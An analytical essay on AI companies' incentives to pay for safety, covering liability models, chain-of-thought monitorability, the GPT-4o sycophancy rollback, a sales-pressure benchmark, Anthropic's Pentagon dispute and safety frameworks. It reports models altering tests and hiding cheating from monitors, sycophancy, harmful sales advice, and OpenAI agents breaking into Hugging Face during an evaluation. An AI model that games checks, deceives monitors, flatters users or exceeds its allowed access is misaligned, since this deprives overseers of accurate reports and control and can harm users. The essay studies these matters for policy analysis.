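A safety gain that is closely linked to ability is more likely to last, provided the test measures something worth having. A model that knows more will hold fewer misconceptions, and no company would give up that knowledge to save money. The safety benefit can't be separated from the knowledge, just as low carbon content can't be separated from natural gas. But because the benefit needs no special spending, scores on such tests are weak evidence of whether a company would pay for safety.

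The 2026 results are similarly mixed. MiniCPM5-1B's low guessing rate shows that a model can admit ignorance without being very capable. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but attacked outsiders more often in AISI's simulations. By contrast, Gray Swan found low cheating rates in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. We can't assume that safety in general will improve or get worse as models become more capable.

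### Who pays for safety training

Tsoy models one provider selling a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An accident costs the firm money through fines or lost reputation. The provider doesn't pay for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

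The cost to a firm of each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of data in the provider's safety training, and *k* is the amount in the firm's own safety training. The constant *a* is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. A larger *β* means accidents become rare faster as data increases. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training helps less with a particular firm's work than the firm's own data does.

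Each firm aims for a certain total amount of safety training and does whatever part of it the provider hasn't done. More safety training by the provider therefore replaces training by the firms, until the firms do none.

The provider does less safety training when its fees capture less of the firms' gain. Suppose the provider keeps half of the gain from each contract, *ρ* is one half, and firms pay by subscription. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit, if the firms also do some. The firms make up the difference, so accidents don't increase, but the industry pays more than it needs to. If the firms leave all the training to the provider, it can do too little, which can lead to more accidents.

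In the model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Making companies pay for harm they previously ignored usually increases safety, if training can prevent most of it. A minimum safety standard also increases safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

The formula assumes that errors become steadily rarer as companies train on more data, so it doesn't suit catastrophic risks. A company can collect thousands of examples of bad legal advice, correct them and see the effect on its customers, but it can't do this with catastrophes.

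### When a company bears only part of the harm

A simpler calculation shows how much it matters who bears the harm. Suppose a model causes harm of 100/√*n*, where *n* is the company's safety effort and each unit of effort costs 0.05. The company bears a share *s* of the harm, through lost sales, fines or lawsuits, and chooses *n* to make its own total cost as small as possible:

100*s*/√*n* + 0.05*n*

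The cheapest choice is *n* = 100 × *s*^(2/3), which gives these results:

| Share of harm the company bears | Effort | Cost of effort | Harm | Harm plus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 1/8 | 25 | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |
| 1/64 | 6.25 | 0.31 | 40 | 40.31 |

The share would be an eighth if, for example, half of the harm fell on customers, they noticed a quarter of that, and nobody else could make the company pay. The company would then cut its effort by three-quarters, and harm would double.

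Harm grows much more slowly than the company's share shrinks, because the first few units of effort prevent the most harm. This favours the self-interest view, since even a weak incentive can prevent a lot of harm when the cheapest precautions are also the most effective. But the pattern may not hold for hidden aims, because cheap precautions might remove the visible signs of those aims without removing the aims themselves.

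If safety work becomes more expensive, the effect is the same as if the company bore a smaller share of the harm. A company that bears all the harm but pays eight times as much for each unit of effort again chooses 25 units. Costs could rise if computing power became scarce, since chips used for safety training can't serve paying customers at the same time. Mines face the same choice between safety and production when metal prices rise.

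Strict liability can't always make a company pay for all the harm it causes. Trout points out that a company without enough assets to pay for an accident has too little reason to prevent it. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible were worth $1 trillion, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage.

The example also shows why outside help may achieve little. Suppose a charity pays for ten units of the same safety work at the company that bears an eighth of the harm. The company still wants 25 units in total, so it does only 15 itself, and harm stays at 20. The charity would have to pay for more than 25 units to reduce harm.

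*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies fund safety up to a level set by their commercial interests, and that this level rose after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It therefore recommends that donors support work companies would not do anyway, such as research on verifying treaties. It adds that preventing small, visible incidents may even be slightly harmful, because such incidents make companies and governments more careful. That is true only if they draw the right lesson and the incidents stay small, and the post presents its model as a simplification.

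### Reasoning that people can read

Many AI models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that this has greatly improved models' performance on complex problems in mathematics, programming and science. Companies adopted the practice mainly for this improvement, but the written steps also let people read some of what leads a model to its answer.

A model's reasoning steps sometimes reveal misconduct that its answer hides. For example, a model may write that it will alter a test because the real task is too hard. For its July 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI looked for cheating by having another AI model review everything the tested models wrote and did, including their reasoning. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

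In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from several leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Models write in ordinary language largely because they learned from human text, and on hard problems they need the written steps as a kind of working memory. Several changes could make the reasoning less readable or less honest:

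- **Shorter reasoning.** Companies pay for computing power with every word a model writes. Training that rewards only correct answers at low cost could lead models to use abbreviations that people can't follow.
- **Reasoning without words.** A model can pass strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of text. If this became cheaper or more accurate, companies would have a reason to switch.
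- **Pressure to look good.** If a company penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it and cheat anyway. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in a 2025 experiment.

A model's readable reasoning may omit something that influenced it. But a monitor that catches some misconduct is better than none, and a model can probably conceal less when a hard task requires it to write out many steps.

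Readable reasoning is a safety gain that came as a side effect of better performance, and it may be easy to get the same performance without it. Suppose written reasoning costs one cent per answer and a hidden method gives equally good answers for 0.4 cents. A company that produces a billion answers a day would save $6 million a day by switching. Keeping the reasoning readable would make sense for the company only if *w* plus any commercial value of being able to read it came to at least 0.6 cents per answer.

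Readable reasoning has some commercial value. Engineers use it to find out why a model failed, and a business may want to know why an agent approved a payment. Those uses might be enough to preserve it in banking or medicine. They are less likely to preserve it in a cheap chatbot, or in an agent that a company uses only for its own research, where a hidden aim could do the most damage.

A company that kept readable reasoning after its rivals had dropped it would bear the extra cost alone, and many of its customers would notice only that its product was slower and more expensive. American railways had a similar reason to delay installing automatic couplers, but couplers became more useful to each railway as others installed them. A company would still have a financial reason to drop readable reasoning even if all its rivals kept it.

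## What AI companies did when safety and revenue pulled apart

A company that kept readable reasoning after a cheaper method appeared would give up profit for safety. Since 2025, several AI companies have publicly faced similar choices because users, business customers, a government or rivals made the safer option less profitable.

### Users who liked being flattered

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened and why the company released the update anyway.

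OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on a combination of measures, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

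Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately but lead to flattery when combined.

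Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI went with the users' feedback, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems like this, even when trial users liked the model.

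OpenAI therefore gave up a version that its trial users had preferred within days of releasing it. Self-interest could explain that, because such obvious flattery was probably bad for its reputation. A model that flattered users more mildly and kept them coming back without drawing complaints would have been a better test of how much the company would sacrifice. A trial that measures what users like would probably not catch such a model.

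### Assistants told to maximise sales

People often encounter an AI model selling something on another company's website. The seller pays for the model and can have interests that conflict with the shopper's. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models behave in that position.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, an assistant sold a range of products, and the more profitable ones could do the buyer more harm. The assistant's instructions included the profit on each product. Every scenario ran at five levels of pressure, from a neutral request to help customers up to an instruction to treat revenue as the only metric and leave out caveats that might delay a purchase.

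One AI model played the customer. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (the assistant fully followed the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

| Model | Company | Catastrophic failures, all subjects | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
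| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 41% | 54% |

Claude was both the best-scoring model and the judge, an obvious reason to suspect that it favoured itself. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with those of other AI judges and of people. They found that Claude's scores correlated closely with the human ones (0.84), and they saw almost no sign of self-favouring.

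None of the models became more careful as the stakes rose. Five of the eight gave harmful answers more often in the more dangerous scenarios. The subject might explain some of that, since most of the models did worst on healthcare, where mistakes can be dangerous. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro recognised in its written reasoning that a cleaning product could produce toxic gas, then recommended it anyway and told the customer to use it undiluted in a closed room.

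Few real shops would instruct an assistant so crudely, and the AI playing the customer was looking for failures. But some failures happened under mild pressure. Grok 4.1 was asked only to mention premium products when appropriate, yet it helped an influencer promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin to survive.

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date. The more durable finding is that companies selling to similar customers trained models that behaved very differently, and that two of them nearly eliminated the problem. Those two may have wanted to protect shoppers, or expected retailers to value an assistant that reduces their legal risk. The test can't distinguish these motives because it doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI lost business by refusing.

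### The Pentagon's demand

The cost of keeping a limit is much easier to see in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

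These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the military was using the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

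Two days later, the company's chief executive explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had fallen behind because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

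Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This estimate comes from a party to the case, but more than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about the dispute, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved a government project to a competing model.

In the switching rule, *w* is normally a penalty for doing harm. Here the government penalized the option that Anthropic considered safer, so *w* became negative, but the company kept the two limits.

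Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

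The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

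The refusal is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a limit that costs it a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted purely on conviction, since it sells itself as the safety-minded company and might have lost customers and staff by giving in. One company's refusal also does little to prevent the harm. Hegseth said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* mentions reports that xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified settings without restrictions, and urges Google and OpenAI to refuse as well, because the Pentagon has only a few leading models to choose from.

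### Character.AI

Companion services sell conversation, so they have a financial reason to keep people talking, including people who would be better off stopping. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions lawsuits that accused one of them, Character.AI, of making "addictive-by-design" bots. The bots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

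Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and the new owner will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18.

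It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the collapse, since companion services can fail for ordinary commercial reasons. If they did contribute, liability made an unsafe product unprofitable, but only after the harm had happened. The families may also receive little compensation, because a bankrupt company can pay claims only from what it has left, and a buyer of its assets in a bankruptcy sale can usually avoid most of the old claims. The new owner will have the same financial reason to keep adults talking as the old one.

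### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

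In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective.

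Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions make it better than a simple promise to match the least careful rival, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk also works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second unsafe model may add little. But each unsafe system adds to the risk of an accident, because each can go wrong separately. If every unsafe system independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19% with two systems and 41% with five.

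According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argues in the new text that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

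The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Within one week, Anthropic abandoned a promise because of its rivals and kept two limits at great expense, even though rivals were ready to take its place. One possible explanation is that the limits were still worth keeping if other companies didn't share them, while the promise was not. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance stays out of it whatever others do, but one that pauses alone loses its position and, Anthropic argued, makes the world no safer. Cost may also have mattered, because a long pause could have ended the business.

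Some revisions increased oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes regular risk reports and external reviews of them. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request those reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

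These procedures have some value because outsiders can criticise a published report. But they replace a promise about how the company would act with promises to keep records and let others check them. The Digital Services Act similarly protected moderation procedures more than any particular level of moderation, though on a larger scale.

Other companies have loosened their limits too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report on the growing military use of commercial AI, including models from companies that once broadly prohibited such use. The institute behind the report has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, so it isn't neutral, but companies' old and new terms of use are public and easy to compare.

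### When a failure makes safety pay

Incentives can also shift towards safety, and may have done so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. An Effective Altruism Forum analysis argues this, and also that visible failures determine how much safety work companies do.

On this account, when AI systems fail in public, companies, governments and voters become more worried, so companies spend more on safety. Failures then become rarer, people relax, and spending stops growing. But as models become more capable, the same amount of safety work prevents fewer failures, so spending has to keep rising. By this reasoning, the break-in happened because OpenAI's spending had fallen behind.

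Suppose a company's AI systems cause 100/*n* incidents a year, where *n* is the company's safety effort, and the public notices a share *s* of them. If the public tolerates at most two visible incidents a year, the company adds effort only until it reaches that number. It stops at *n* = 50*s*, which leaves a total of 2/*s* incidents a year.

| Share of incidents that people notice | Safety effort | Visible incidents | All incidents |
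|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 20 |

If people notice only a tenth of the incidents, the public sees the same number but ten times as many occur. If a harm gives no sign until it is catastrophic, this process produces no effort to prevent it. The analysis makes a similar point about AI systems able to seize power. Until systems reach that stage, poor safety produces warnings that people can learn from, but afterwards it may produce a takeover instead.

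OpenAI's next steps partly fit the argument. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had changed several safety practices and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The sycophancy episode also fits, since OpenAI didn't promise to test for flattery until flattery had caused trouble.

But OpenAI said it also made the August changes because it had concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold was already in the framework, so at least some of the extra work may have come from a rule OpenAI wrote before anything went wrong. Because OpenAI had both reasons at the same time, we can't tell how much it would have done for either one alone.

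Worry may also fade. Owners of coal mines near a disaster had good reason to relax once the pressure eased. Only a few months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in, too few to tell whether AI companies will relax.

A company can also respond to public alarm by hiding failures instead of preventing them, for instance by training a model not to mention its cheating. That lowers *s*, which satisfies the public even as total harm rises. The analysis includes a warning against safety work that only improves visible measures.

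The author wants donors to support political advocacy, so that governments make good use of the warnings. Another option is to make hidden failures visible before they do damage. In the model, if testers or auditors raised the share of incidents that people notice from 10% to 50%, the company would increase its effort from 5 to 25 and total incidents would fall from 20 to 4. This would be hardest for hidden aims, because a capable AI system might recognise the tests.

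### Lawsuits and insurance

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Hugging Face was not a customer in the evaluation, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to prevent the break-in. A court award could give it a financial reason to prevent such attacks. But the case has only begun, and lawsuits will not help much with failures that nobody notices, because someone must know about the harm and trace it to a company before suing.

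Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular bill. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer covering only its expected losses would charge $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the premium to $5 million, so the company would gain by paying $3 million for it.

That works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is effective. If it charges every AI company the same, the company that buys the safeguard is $3 million worse off. American workers' compensation had this weakness in small firms. Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few large claims. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so neither the insurer nor a company that couldn't pay the rest has much reason to prevent damage above the cap.

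### The White House accord

Audits might give insurers and customers some of the information they lack. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

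The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may also be reluctant to criticise it, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The accord's durability is a bigger concern, because it is voluntary and depends on an administration that seven months earlier had punished a company for keeping two safety limits. If the White House loses interest, officials and companies could let the accord lapse without repealing anything, much as Pentagon officials stopped work on civilian harm before anyone ordered them to.

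### When a weak rule makes things worse

Laws are harder to abandon than voluntary promises, and some are based on the promises companies made. GovAI credits the voluntary frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). This roughly fits the stepping-stone view. But California's law mostly requires developers to publish and follow a framework that they still mostly write themselves, so a company can weaken its promises and still comply.

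A weak rule may even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer moves first. Both can improve the system's safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

A simplified version with safety alone shows the mechanism. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*²/100.

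| Minimum safety rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist must reach 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5 | 2.25 |
| Developer must reach 50, specialist 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 25 units of safety, and the product reaches 50. A rule that requires the specialist to reach 45 lowers safety to 45, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 45 regardless, so it does no safety work, and the specialist does only what the law requires.

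In the third row, a stricter rule binds both companies. Each earns more than it did with no rule, because neither can leave the safety work to the other. Without the rule, a company that adds a unit of safety pays the whole cost but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so both add too little.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in a broad class of such models, provided the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. It can backfire when it binds the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it binds only the developer.

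In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises safety instead of backfiring, so the backfire depends on how a model describes the relationship between the companies. Nobody has observed the backfire in the AI industry. In the Laufer model, the developer has to know in advance that specialists will make up the difference, but real specialists may be unable to repair a general model's faults, especially hidden ones.

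The Californian law and the European code that OpenAI's document covers both apply to developers of general models, and Laufer and colleagues find no backfire from regulating those developers. The risk of backfire would be greater if the rules applied only to the hospitals, banks and shops that use the models.
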